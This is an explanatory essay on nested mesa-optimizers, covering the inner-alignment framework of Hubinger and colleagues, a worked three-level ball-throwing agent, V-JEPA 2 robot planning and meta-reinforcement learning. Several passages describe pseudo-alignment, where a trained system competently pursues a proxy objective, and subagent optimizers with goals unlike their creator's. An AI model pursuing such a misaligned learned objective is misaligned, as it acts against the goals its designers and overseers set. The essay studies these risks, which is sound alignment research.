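# Nested mesa-optimizers: optimization at the levels of policy, action and prediction

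## What a mesa-optimizer is, and three ways one optimizer can sit inside another

A mesa-optimizer is a trained machine-learning system that runs its own optimization. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the word as a counterpart to "meta-optimizer", which is an optimizer that tunes another optimizer below it. The standard picture has two optimizers, the training process and, one level below it, the network it produces. Nested mesa-optimizers involve more than two, because the trained network contains a further optimizer, builds one, or represents one that exists in the world.

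Whether any real system fits that description depends heavily on what counts as an optimizer, which takes a few simpler terms to define. Take a program that steers a small robot through a maze. Its *policy* is the rule that maps each situation to an action, such as turning left when there is a wall ahead and an opening on the left. An *objective* is a function that scores outcomes, say 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for anything else. Engineers get a good policy by *training* a neural network rather than writing the rule themselves. The network's behavior depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which an algorithm adjusts until the score improves. The usual algorithm, gradient descent, works out in which direction a small change to each weight would raise the score, makes the change, and repeats. *Search* means going through candidates, scoring them and keeping the best. To compare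 routes without driving them, the robot also needs a *world model*, the part of a system that predicts what follows from a state and an action.

A robot can also get through mazes without searching at run time. Training may have filled its network with associations between what the camera shows and which way to turn, so the network outputs the turn directly. Machine-learning researchers call this amortized computation, because the work was done during training. This robot may be hard to distinguish from one that searches if you only observe its behavior.

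### What counts as an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through a space of candidates (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches over weights, and a planning program also qualifies. A bottle cap could be described as maximizing the water kept in the bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the search for a good design was done by the person who designed it and not by the cap. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, since they don't optimize anything themselves, even though training has optimized them for low error.

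Whether a system is a mesa-optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm inside it rather than on its behavior. Evan Hubinger defended this definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He argued that a network full of heuristics and a network that searches may give identical outputs on all the training data but behave differently in a new situation, which is where the danger lies. He gave OpenAI Five, a set of agents that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, as a doubtful case. The agents looked as if they were trying to win, but he guessed that they ran on a large bundle of heuristics with little search and had no very coherent objective.

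The host, Daniel Filan, tested the definition with a badly written maze program that finds the shortest path. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of the path, and its function "my_maximizer" minimizes that length. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of "my_utility", because that is what the program as a whole maximizes. Someone who inspects a neural network has the same difficulty identifying its objective, and has no variable names to go by.

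The definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues concede that no general and precise definition of "optimizer" exists, and that neural networks are so opaque that any judgment about whether one is an optimizer is uncertain. They also admit, in a footnote, that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for the coherent goal-pursuit that worries them. The definition is still useful for asking about nesting, because we can test part of a system against it as well as the whole.

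### Two objectives, and a maze with red doors

Once a trained network is an optimizer, two objectives are in play. The *base objective* is what the training process (the *base optimizer*) selects for. The *mesa-objective* is what the network searches for when it runs. Programmers write the first. They do not write the second; it is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training. Hubinger and colleagues put the relation in two lines, on the simplifying assumption that the network finds the best policy for its own objective:

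$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\right]$$

$$\pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right]$$

Here θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the policy that a network with those weights arrives at. In the top line, training picks the weights whose policy scores best on the base objective. In the bottom line, the network picks the policy that scores best on its own. The mesa-objective appears nowhere in the top line. Training scores the policy and has no direct grip on the objective that produced it. *Inner alignment* is agreement between the two objectives. (Outer alignment is a separate matter: whether the base objective captures what the programmers wanted in the first place.)

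Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door happens to be red during training. The base objective gives 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. A different objective, 1 for reaching something red, gives exactly the same scores on the training mazes, so training cannot distinguish the two. The agent then enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. If it goes to a blue door, its objective was the right one or close to it. If it walks competently to a red object, they call the outcome *pseudo-alignment*. The agent may also blunder about, which is an ordinary failure and much less worrying, because an agent that can't navigate can't pursue the wrong goal effectively.

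A further optimizer inside the network would add a third line to the formula, with a third objective. Training would shape that objective even less directly, because it would score the outer policy, which depends on the network's search, which depends on the inner search's result. A network could have the right objective at one level and the wrong one at the next.

### Is the network the optimizer, or does it contain one?

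Hubinger and colleagues use "mesa-optimizer" to mean a whole neural network, seen as one particular kind of algorithm that training might find. Early in their paper, they warn against picturing it as a subsystem or subagent inside a larger network, as people new to the idea tend to do. The warning is reasonable, because training keeps whatever improves the score of the network as a whole. Planning can clearly improve that score, but it's much less clear what the network would gain if one part of it became an agent with separate goals.

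A paragraph in the same paper, on tasks that involve people, complicates this usage. People often act as optimizers, so a network that predicts them probably has to reason about optimization, and Hubinger and colleagues suspect that such a network could reuse the same machinery to do its own optimizing. Some early readers of the paper objected here. Suppose the network uses one block of search machinery both to predict what other agents will do and to plan toward an objective of its own. Training has then produced a policy that determines how the machinery gets used. That policy *contains* an optimizer, but it seems wrong to say that it *is* one, and the optimizer inside starts to look rather like the subagent that the warning ruled out.

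The reply in defense of the paper was that training would have produced all of the machinery. On this view, the whole system still qualifies as a mesa-optimizer because the machinery is inside the network, which can use it for prediction or planning. The term excludes only a search that programmers built in by hand. That is correct, but the objectors had already granted that the network learned everything. They were questioning how the part that searches relates to the whole that acts, and knowing that training produced the part doesn't answer that.

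When there are only two optimizers, the disagreement is mostly about words. If a search inside the network determines what the robot does, the objective of that search has to agree with the base objective, whether "mesa-optimizer" refers to the search or to the whole network. The disagreement matters when there are three or more optimizers. If "mesa-optimizer" always refers to the whole network, each trained network is at most one mesa-optimizer, so by definition one can't be inside another. Nesting therefore requires the "contains" reading. To ask whether a learned planner runs a second search during its planning, we have to be able to claim that a specific part of the network searches, with a specific objective, while the rest does something else.

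In the AXRP interview, Filan asked whether he is a mesa-mesa-optimizer when he makes a plan for the year that includes some games of Go, and then plans his moves during a game. Hubinger thought Filan isn't really one, because he probably uses the same machinery for the moves as for the year. That makes him one optimizer that optimizes for different things at different times. A second level would require an additional internal search, over possible optimization strategies or over possible models to do the optimizing, which then selects one of them.

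That test is demanding, and it counts machinery. One could count searches instead. A program with a single search routine can call that routine recursively, so that two searches are under way at once, each with its own candidates and possibly its own objective. Filan's game of Go fails this test too, because the planning for the year is over, or at least suspended, by the time he sits down at the board. But a planner that ran a new search to evaluate each of its options would pass this test and might fail Hubinger's. Counting searches seems better for asking what can go wrong, since any objective can be the wrong one. The amount of machinery matters more to someone who wants to find the search inside a network.

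*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from the Winter 2022 cohort of a training program for alignment researchers, argues that we should not expect current networks to contain a separate search module. It predicts a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like abilities mixed in. It compares this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who runs no real tree search and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower searching. Part of the argument is about space. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, passes its input through a fixed stack of layers and cannot loop back. A clean search repeats one step many times, so each repetition would need its own copy of the step in a later layer, and according to the post, heuristics probably use the space better. A commenter disagreed, arguing that networks can pack many computations into the same layer, so they might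 well have room for the copies if a general search process lowered the error on enough different tasks.

The post also makes some predictions that researchers could check. One is that a general-purpose language model will suggest chess moves and Go moves with different internal circuits, although one search algorithm could in principle serve for both. If so, such models lack the shared machinery in Hubinger's answer, and a count of the optimizers inside a single pass through the network would be fairly arbitrary. The 2019 definition doesn't help much with the counting either. The post points out that an attention layer, the component of a transformer that scans many inputs and reweighs them, arguably already performs a search according to an objective, yet hardly anyone wants to count it as an optimizer. The doubt is strongest for a single pass through a network without recurrence. The post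 says that its arguments would need rethinking for more recurrent architectures, and it treats models that write out their reasoning step by step, or that have a memory to plan in, as more capable of the kind of optimization that matters.

### Called, created and modelled optimizers

"One optimizer inside another" covers at least three different relations, and they fail in different ways.

A *called optimizer* runs as a step of another optimizer's search. For example, someone with five errands tries different orders and uses a navigation app to find the best route for each. The app searches over routes, and the person uses its result to score each order. If the person wants to save fuel but the app minimizes driving time, the scores accurately measure time instead of fuel, and the plan comes out bad even though the outer search worked correctly. The plan can also be bad when the app and the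 person have the same objective, because the person picks the order with the best score and so tends to pick one for which the app's estimate was too favorable. In both cases the fault appears in the outer optimizer's choices, and it lasts only as long as the person keeps using the app, because the app does nothing between requests.

Hubinger gave a possible real example in the AXRP interview. MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, combines a hand-written tree search with learned networks that model the world and estimate how good a position is. He suggested that if the hand-written search is not the kind the problem requires, optimization might also develop inside one of the learned networks. The outer search would then trigger an inner search each time it used that network. He had no evidence that this happens.

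A *created optimizer* is one that an existing optimizer builds or trains and that can then run by itself. Suppose a shop owner trains a manager and judges her by weekly sales. The manager comes to care only about sales, and while the owner is abroad she discounts everything to below cost. The owner may have understood perfectly well what the shop was for. The damage can continue without anyone consulting the manager, and dismissing the owner would not stop it. The mismatch stays hidden as long as sales and profit move together, as red things and doors did in the maze.

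The relation between gradient descent and an ordinary mesa-optimizer is already of this kind, as, loosely, is the one between natural selection and human beings. It becomes nested when the trained system makes a further optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues generally have in mind a creator that is a simple algorithm rather than an intelligent agent that chooses to make a subagent, though they note that some of their considerations also apply to such an agent.

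A *modelled optimizer* is an optimizer in the world that a predictor represents in order to predict it. For example, a chess player predicts her opponent's reply by looking for the move that would be best for him. When this fails, the usual result is a wrong forecast, perhaps because he is tired or likes to attack, and her own aim is still to win. A stranger failure would be for the opponent's aim to influence her own choice of moves. This is less far-fetched for a network trained only to predict than for a chess player. Hubinger and colleagues raise a similar possibility when they suggest that predicting people might require a process similar to human judgment, including internal motives.

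The chess player can predict her opponent's move without searching on his behalf. If she has played him a hundred times, she may know what he does in such positions, so she runs no second search even though her world contains another optimizer. If she works through his options, she also runs a called optimizer whose objective is his. One system can therefore be an example of two of these relations at once, and we need evidence about how the predictor works internally to tell whether it is.

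### Four questions for any claimed case

Descriptions of nested optimization come cheap. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay on gwern.net, interprets firms, markets, evolution, multicellular life and even Internet communities as optimization problems with several levels. That can be a fruitful way to look at them, but a market, for one, has no objective function represented anywhere in it, and on the strict 2019 definition it would not count as an optimizer, however efficient its prices. The same four questions help to sort a toy agent, a game-playing network and a language model that trains other models:

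1. Which levels optimize? A level is an optimizer's place in the arrangement (it has nothing to do with the layers of a neural network), and something that only produces good answers, by amortized computation or in the manner of a bottle cap, does not occupy one.
2. For what objective does each level search? Filan's maze program is the reason to ask what the mechanism computes and to distrust the labels. Two levels may also share an objective, in which case there is nesting without a conflict of aims.
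3. What is the evidence? Sometimes a programmer wrote the search and there is nothing to prove. For a learned search, good behavior is weak evidence, because heuristics can produce it too. Measurements inside the network are better, and it is better still if researchers can change the internal plan and watch the behavior change with it.
4. What goes wrong between the levels? The objectives may differ, as in the maze. But an inner search can also have the right objective and return a poor answer, or an outer search can exploit the inner one's errors, and neither of those calls for the same repair as a wrong goal.

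## A three-level example: an agent that throws a ball and predicts its flight by minimizing action

A programmer can easily write three searches in which each one runs the next as a step. Because the programmer wrote all three, we know how each one works and can trace an error from one level to another with simple arithmetic. The agent stands below a ledge and has to throw a ball straight up, at least as high as the ledge. The first search sets how cautious the agent's throwing rule should be. The second picks a throw for the current ledge, using the third to predict how high each throw would go.

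The example is invented. Its closest match in the literature is a passage in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act on. The agent in that passage, Emmy, might start other optimizers as subroutines while she optimizes, intentionally or not, and they can cause problems if they become too powerful and don't share her goals. The ball-throwing agent also has optimizers as subroutines. It fails even though they are very weak and none of them has an objectionable goal.

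### The physicist's action

The prediction search minimizes what physicists call the action, a number assigned to the whole path of a moving object. To avoid confusion with the agent's own actions, from here on we call this number S and what the agent does a throw.

To calculate S, take the ball's kinetic energy (the energy of its motion) at each moment, subtract its potential energy (which grows with its height), and add up the differences over the whole flight. For a ball of 1 kg at height x with speed v, and with g for the strength of gravity, this is

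$$S = \int_0^T \left(\tfrac{1}{2}v^2 - g\,x\right) dt$$

The principle of least action compares all paths with the same start and end points and the same start and end times. A thrown ball follows the path with the smallest S, though not everything does. Richard Feynman used a thrown object to introduce the principle in *A special lecture*, a chapter of his physics course.

The principle makes some sense if you imagine choosing the path yourself. Potential energy counts negatively, so you would like the ball to spend its time high above the ground. But it has to be back in the hand after T seconds, and the higher it goes, the faster it has to travel, which adds kinetic energy. The real path is the compromise that makes the action smallest.

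A path has infinitely many points, so a program needs a simpler version. Let the ball rise in a straight line (on a graph of height against time) to some height y at the halfway moment, and then come down in a straight line. Now y is the only unknown. Taylor (2000), in *The Principle of Least Action*, a set of exercises for physics students, built paths from straight segments in this way and took the potential energy at the middle of each one. Write d for half the flight time, T/2. On both segments the speed is y/d and the average height is y/2, so

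$$S(y) = 2d\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{y}{d}\right)^2 - g\,\tfrac{y}{2}\right] = \frac{y^2}{d} - g\,d\,y$$

The slope of this curve is 2y/d − gd, which is zero at y = gd²/2, or gT²/8. With g rounded to 10 m/s², a ball that comes back after 2 seconds peaks at 5 m. The formula is exact for a ball without air resistance, even though a real ball doesn't fly in two straight lines, because gravity is constant. With most other forces, the predicted peak would be somewhat off.

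A program can find the minimum by gradient descent on y. If each step subtracts d/4 times the slope, it gives

$$y_{\text{new}} = y - \frac{d}{4}\left(\frac{2y}{d} - g\,d\right) = \frac{1}{2}\left(y + \frac{g\,d^2}{2}\right)$$

which is the average of the old guess and the right answer. Each step therefore halves the error. For a flight of 2 seconds and a first guess of 10 m, the guesses run 10, 7.5, 6.25, 5.625 and so on toward 5.

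### Three searches, each inside the next

The agent's levels, from the inside out, are these:

- **Prediction.** Given a flight time T, search over heights y for the one with the smallest S. The result is the predicted peak.
- **Action.** Given a ledge of height h and a safety margin m, go through the flight times 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds and pick the smallest whose predicted peak reaches h + m. The arm then launches the ball at 5T meters per second, the speed at which it comes back after T seconds.
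- **Policy.** Go through the margins 0, 0.5, 1 and so on (in meters) and pick the smallest with which the agent clears every ledge in a training set, throwing real balls.

The agent's policy is the rule that maps each ledge height to a throw. Only the rule's margin can vary, so a search over margins is a search over policies.

All three levels meet the strict definition of an optimizer. Each of the two inner levels is also a called optimizer, like the navigation app, because another level runs it. To test one margin, the policy level runs the action level on each training ledge, and the action level runs the prediction level for each throw it considers, so the computation multiplies even in this small agent. After training, the margin is fixed and only the action and prediction searches still run.

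None of the three optimizers is a mesa-optimizer, because a programmer wrote them all. But if gradient descent were the policy-level optimizer and it trained a neural network that learned the two inner searches, the action level would be a mesa-optimizer with another inside it. This holds at least for anyone who accepts that a network can contain an optimizer without itself being an optimizer.

The three levels have different objectives: the smallest S, the shortest flight and the smallest margin. This causes no trouble as long as the predictions are right. With exact predictions and a margin of 0, the agent clears every ledge up to 20 m, the limit of its strongest throw. So an inner search can serve the outer search's objective even when its own is different.

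### How an error gets from one level to the next

A worse version of the predictor starts with a guess of twice the true peak, and the programmer stops it after two steps to save time. Each step halves the error, so it falls from 100% to 25%, and every predicted peak is a quarter too high.

| Flight time (s) | True peak (m) | Predicted peak (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 5 | 6.25 |
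| 3 | 11.25 | 14.06 |
| 4 | 20 | 25 |

The training set has ledges of 1, 4 and 6 m. The policy level first tries a margin of 0. The agent clears the 1 m ledge with a 1-second throw and the 4 m ledge with a 2-second throw. It picks the 2-second throw again for the 6 m ledge because it predicts a peak of 6.25 m, but the ball only reaches 5 m, so a margin of 0 fails.

With a margin of 0.5, the 6 m ledge requires a predicted peak of 6.5 m. The 2-second throw no longer qualifies, so the agent takes the 3-second throw, and the ball reaches 11.25 m. The agent still clears the two lower ledges, so it now clears all three. The policy level therefore selects m = 0.5, and training ends.

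The agent then faces a 13 m ledge, for which it needs a predicted peak of at least 13.5 m. It chooses a 3-second throw, with a predicted peak of 14.06 m, but the ball rises only to 11.25 m, almost two meters short. A 4-second throw would have cleared the ledge easily, but the agent never considers it because it takes the shortest flight whose predicted peak is high enough.

Training didn't reveal the predictor's error because the policy level receives only hits and misses, and a half-meter margin was enough to turn its one miss into a hit. But the error grows with height, so a constant margin is the wrong kind of correction. The 3-second predictions are 2.81 m too high, and the agent would need a margin of 3 m to be safe on every ledge within its reach.

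The unfamiliar height only partly explains the failure at 13 m, which is more than twice the height of the highest training ledge. The agent also fails at 5.5 m, which is inside the training range. There it needs a predicted peak of 6 m and picks the 2-second throw, but the ball reaches only 5 m. The agent fails when a ledge is higher than the throw's true peak but not higher than its predicted peak minus the margin. By chance, none of the training ledges fell in those gaps.

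Like the person with five errands, the action level makes prediction errors more harmful by choosing among options. Most of the time, a prediction that is off by a quarter does no harm because the throw still clears the ledge. But the action level picks a throw that only seems good enough over a longer one that would work.

A better predictor solves only part of the problem. If the programmer allows a third step, the predictions are too high by only an eighth, and the 2-second throw has a predicted peak of 5.63 m. On the 6 m ledge the agent now takes the 3-second throw without any margin, so the policy level settles on m = 0. The agent now clears the 13 m ledge but still fails at 5.5 m and 12 m. Improving the predictor removed the only evidence that had led the policy level to set a margin, so part of the benefit was lost.

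The prediction level of this agent minimizes the right quantity but stops too soon. No level has a hostile or mistaken goal, whereas the agent in the maze with red doors competently pursued the wrong goal. The two failures look similar from outside, since both agents scored perfectly in training and failed later, but they need different repairs. Here a programmer could compare each predicted peak with the height that the ball actually reached. A single throw would reveal the 25% error, and this information was available throughout training, even in the successful throws. The policy level did not use it because its objective counts only cleared ledges.

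### Does anyone predict physics this way?

Physicists normally use the principle of least action to derive equations of motion, and then solve those. *Nature's Cost Function* (Strang, Caruso and Greydanus, 2023) instead minimizes S directly by gradient descent. It divides a path into many time slices rather than two, and a computer calculates the slope of S with respect to every point. The start and end of the path stay fixed, and the points between them move until S stops falling.

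They tried the method on six systems: a body in free fall, a pendulum, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another), three bodies attracting one another by gravity, a simple gas, and the inner planets of the solar system over two months. For comparison, they also computed each motion the usual way, step by step from the equations. The minimized paths were nearly identical to these baselines for all six systems. The mean squared difference from the baseline fell by a factor of about 1,700 for the three bodies and about 10 for the pendulum. Most runs took 500 minimization steps, but the three-body system required 1,000 for a near-exact match.

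Strang and colleagues started the minimization from the baseline path with random noise added, and gradient descent removed the noise. The experiments therefore show that a search over paths can recover the right motion when it starts close to that motion, but they are weaker evidence that such a search could predict a motion nobody has computed yet.

They started close to the answer because of what they call the *unconstrained energy effect*. In the pendulum experiment, gradient descent first arrived at the baseline path. When they let it continue, it moved to another path, on which the pendulum swings up, hangs vertically for a while and then falls into the required final position. This motion is also physically valid. It joins the same two endpoints in the same time but with a different total energy, which the set-up did not fix. Adding a penalty for the wrong energy helped to a degree,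 but starting near the baseline and stopping early worked best.

For the ball-throwing agent, more steps always improved the prediction. For the pendulum, extra steps lowered S further but moved the result away from the motion the researchers wanted. They wanted to predict how the pendulum moves when released at a given speed, but the search looked for a path with low S between two given endpoints. An outer search that used this predictor would get such a path instead of the motion it needed, and running the inner search for longer would not help.

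### Least action is not always least

Another difficulty is that real paths don't always minimize S. They only make S *stationary*, which means that a tiny change to the path leaves S unchanged to first approximation. A stationary point can be a minimum, like the bottom of a valley, or a saddle point, like a mountain pass, which is a low point along the ridge and a high point along the road. Gray and Taylor (2007), in *When action is not least*, worked out when each occurs for a particle moving in one dimension. S is a true minimum for any path that is short enough. In most force fields that don't change with time, it becomes a saddle point once the path is long enough. It is never a true maximum, because adding small wiggles to a path always raises S. Calling it a maximum is a common error, which Gray and Taylor say they made in earlier work.

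Gray and Taylor explain the change with a rubber band on a slippery globe. A band stretched from the north pole to a point short of the south pole takes the shortest route, and it snaps back if you pull it aside. If the band runs past the south pole and partway up the other side, a pull to one side makes it slide around the back of the globe, where the route is shorter. Its original path also followed a great circle, but that path was not a minimum. The change happens at the first point where neighboring paths from the same start meet again, which Gray and Taylor, following the mathematician Jacobi, call the kinetic focus.

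In uniform gravity, balls thrown from the same spot at the same moment with different speeds never meet again. A thrown ball therefore has no kinetic focus, and its S is a true minimum for a flight of any length. The two-segment formula is consistent with this, since its curve bends upward with strength 2/d, which is positive for every flight time.

Replace gravity with a spring of stiffness k that pulls the ball back toward the hand, and the same two-segment calculation gives

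$$S(y) = y^2\left(\frac{1}{d} - \frac{k\,d}{4}\right)$$

For short times the bracket is positive, and gradient descent finds the minimum at y = 0, where the ball validly stays at rest. When T is greater than 4/√k, the bracket is negative, so S falls without limit as y moves away from zero, and a program that minimizes it will return ever larger heights that no ball would reach. If the path is finely divided, this change happens at T = π/√k, half a period of the oscillation. The agent would therefore work with gravity but fail with a spring when T is too long, even though its program would be almost the same in both cases.

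### The same flight without a search

Minimizing S requires knowing in advance where the path starts and ends, but the end is usually what one wants to predict. The agent avoids this problem by choosing the return time itself. Strang and colleagues took their endpoints from the baseline simulation, so the ordinary method had already made the prediction.

Fixed endpoints are useful when both are known. *Six Experiments in Action Minimization*, a blog post about the same work, gives the example of a satellite that images clouds less well at night. The evening and morning images are available, and the goal is to fill in the hours between them. The post also mentions smoke in a video game, where the smoke's final position hardly matters as long as it moves plausibly on the way.

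The usual method is to start from the present position and speed and compute the next moment, then the one after it. Take the ball with a flight time of 2 seconds, which leaves the hand at 10 meters per second, and go forward in half-second steps:

| Time (s) | Height (m) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3.75 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3.75 | −5 |
| 2 | 0 | −10 |

Each line follows from the one before. The program never compares candidates or scores anything, so it's not an optimizer, but it gets the same peak of 5 m. The agent could also use the formula gT²/8, or a list of the four correct peaks, as a network with amortized predictions might. If the programmer replaced the search over heights with any of these, the action level would receive the same kind of number as before, and the agent would have one fewer optimizer.

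We can't identify nested optimizers just by thinking about the task. Even if a ball's flight minimizes S, a network that predicts the flight well need not have learned to minimize S. The ball is no more an optimizer than the bottle cap is, and good predictions of its flight can come from an optimizer or from something much simpler. Some networks, such as Energy-Based Transformers, do predict by minimizing a learned function, but we know this from their design rather than from the quality of their predictions.

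### A robot arm that searches over actions

A robot planner from Meta has an action level and a prediction level much like the agent's, except that its predictor is a neural network. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to turn images into *representations*, arrays of numbers that capture what is in a scene. They then froze this network and trained a second one, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm. The second network is the world model. It takes the arm's position, a proposed movement and the representation of the current camera image, and predicts the representation of the next image.

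To make the arm do something, the researchers provide a picture of the desired result. The planner then looks for movements whose predicted outcome resembles the picture. It minimizes

$$E(a_{1:T}) = \left\lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s, z) - z_{\text{goal}} \right\rVert_1$$

where a₁ to a_T are the proposed movements, s and z are the present state of the arm and the representation of the present image, P is the learned predictor, and z_goal is the representation of the goal picture. The bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences between the two arrays.

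The program searches with the cross-entropy method. It draws many random movements, runs the predictor on each, and keeps the few with the lowest E. It then draws a new batch centered on those and repeats. In the experiments on planning speed, it drew 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per movement. The arm makes only the first movement of the best plan, then the camera takes a new image and the search begins again.

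Assran and colleagues tested the planner in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data, with ten trials per task in each. They compared it with Octo, a model trained to imitate recorded robot movements, which outputs movements without such a search. The table gives the average success rates for the two laboratories.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
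| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

Each figure comes from only twenty trials, so small differences mean little, but most of these differences are not small. For picking and placing, the researchers gave the planner three pictures in turn, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination, and in place, and fixed the number of steps for each. So people did the longer-range part of the planning, and the search only had to get from one picture to the next.

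The predictor has an error that doesn't show in the success rates. Assran and colleagues mapped E for one reaching task in which the correct movement was 0.1 units to one side. E was lowest at about 0.05, half the right distance. This hardly matters if the planner gets a new observation after every step, because an arm that always covers half of the remaining distance still arrives, just more slowly. It can therefore score 100% for reaching even when the estimate of distance is quite bad. The error would matter for a planner that had to commit to a whole sequence of movements in advance, as the ball-throwing agent does when it lets go of the ball.

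The camera position is something like the agent's safety margin. The predictor has to infer from the image which way the arm will move, and the base of the robot is often out of view. The researchers report that they tried different camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well in all their experiments. In doing so, they were searching at the policy level, with success on the available tasks as the objective. The position they found may be good in general, or it may be one where the predictor's errors happen to do little harm on those tasks, and we can't tell which from the success rates. They did measure how sensitive the predictor is to the camera's position, a kind of separate check that the ball-throwing agent never received.

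They also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because longer movements are rare in the training data and the predictor is less reliable for them. The limit keeps the search away from movements for which the predictor is most likely to wrongly predict a good result.

Changing only the predictor helps show how much a planner's success depends on it. *V-JEPA 2* includes one such comparison, which replaces the predictor with a video-generating model called Cosmos. With Cosmos, the planner succeeded 80% of the time at reaching and 0% at picking and placing. But Cosmos is so slow that the search could draw only a tenth as many samples and still took four minutes per movement, so part of the gap between the two predictors' results may come from a weaker search. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) has a cleaner test on another set of robot-arm tasks. A new predictor for V-JEPA 2.1, the next version of Meta's model,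 raised planning success from 35.2% to 58.3%, with the same image representation and the same way of scoring distance from the goal.

However, a predictor with lower error on its training objective doesn't always lead to better plans. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained predictors of many sizes, up to 8 billion parameters, with the same division between a learned predictor and a search over movements. In simulated kitchens, more training improved both prediction and planning as long as the arm could simply move toward the goal. When a large appliance was in the way, this no longer held, and a planner with 300 million parameters did better than one with a billion. Zholus and colleagues attribute this to the training, because the models had practiced feeding their own predictions back in for only two steps, and a route around an obstacle takes more. After they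 extended this practice to ten steps and used sharper images in the last phase of training, the larger models led again.

On a real arm with a single goal picture and no intermediate ones, their largest model grasped objects in 67% of trials, lifted them in 50%, and picked and placed them in 27%. V-JEPA 2-AC's 80% and 65% came from easier tasks with three pictures, so the 27% does not show a decline. π0.5, which outputs movements directly from a written instruction, reached 53% on picking and placing and 0% on lifting. Zholus and colleagues warn that this is not a fair comparison, since the models had different training and kinds of instruction. Still, the results are a reminder that explicit search does not always perform better.

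In both of Meta's planners, engineers wrote the search over movements, including its objective and the number of samples. Training produced the predictor and the image representations. People supplied the goals and did any selection of policies. The planner is therefore an optimizer that calls a learned predictor. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because training did not produce it, and no one has shown that the predictor is one. The predictor computes the next representation in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. An inner search could in principle have developed in those layers, as Hubinger suggested for MuZero's learned networks, but good predictions are not evidence of one.

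## A recurrent network that learned its own reinforcement-learning algorithm

Engineers wrote the searches in both the ball-throwing agent and Meta's robot planners. In *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues instead trained a network that developed a learning procedure nobody had written. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to high reward. Wang and colleagues used one reinforcement-learning algorithm to train a network that then carried out another, and they call this deep *meta-reinforcement learning*.

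In one experiment the network also seemed to plan ahead. This could mean there are three nested optimizers, with training producing a learning rule that uses a planner. The evidence that the learning rule and the planner are optimizers is much weaker than it first looks.

### Learning with frozen weights

A recurrent network carries some of its internal activity over from one step to the next, which gives it a short-term memory. In the simpler experiments the network had only 48 memory units. At each step it received the action it had just taken and the reward that followed, and it output the next action. Leaving out its other inputs, we can write this as

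$$h_t = f_\theta(h_{t-1},\, a_{t-1},\, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid h_t)$$

where h is the internal activity, a the action, r the reward and θ the weights.

Training consists of thousands of short episodes, each with a new task from the same family. The programmers clear h at the start of every episode but keep the weights θ, which a standard algorithm called advantage actor-critic adjusts to increase the total reward. Because the task changes every episode, the weights can store a way of using the rewards received so far, but not the answer to a particular task.

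After training, Wang and colleagues froze the weights and gave the network new tasks. It still improved within each episode. The improvement had to come from changes in the hidden state h, because nothing else in the network was changing. When they removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance.

Such a network can be correctly described as learning within an episode or as following one fixed policy after training, where the policy's input is the whole history of actions and rewards. The second description is a reason not to assume that a system that learns must also search.

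### How good is the learned rule?

The basic test is the bandit problem, in which each of several slot-machine arms pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. The agent has to divide its pulls between finding the best arm and using it. Wang and colleagues compared their network with three standard methods. UCB gives extra weight to arms whose payouts are still uncertain, since they might be good. Thompson sampling draws a random estimate for each arm from a probability distribution based on the results so far, then plays the arm with the highest estimate. The Gittins index is optimal under certain assumptions. With two arms and 100 pulls per episode, the network lost less reward than UCB and Thompson sampling but more than the Gittins index.

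Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, obtained a parallel result with another type of recurrent network and another training algorithm. Their table gives the average total reward over 1,000 new problems, including these:

| Pulls | Arms | Random | Thompson | UCB1 | Gittins | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.4 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
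| 500 | 10 | 249.0 | 429.5 | 437.1 | 437.8 | 432.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 249.6 | 427.2 | 457.6 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

The network can slightly beat the Gittins method in short episodes, partly because the Gittins scores came from approximations and the method is optimal for an endless series of pulls with discounted rewards rather than a short one. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, the network did clearly worse. Duan and colleagues then trained the same architecture to imitate the Gittins method, and it matched the Gittins score. So the architecture could represent a better rule than the one reinforcement learning had found.

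The learned rule can differ a lot from the algorithm that produced it. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, compared the learning rates of the two. A learning rate determines how far each new result shifts a learner's estimates. The training algorithm's rate was 0.00005. The rate that best described the frozen network's choices was orders of magnitude larger, and it rose when the payout probabilities changed quickly. About 37% of the memory units tracked how changeable the task was.

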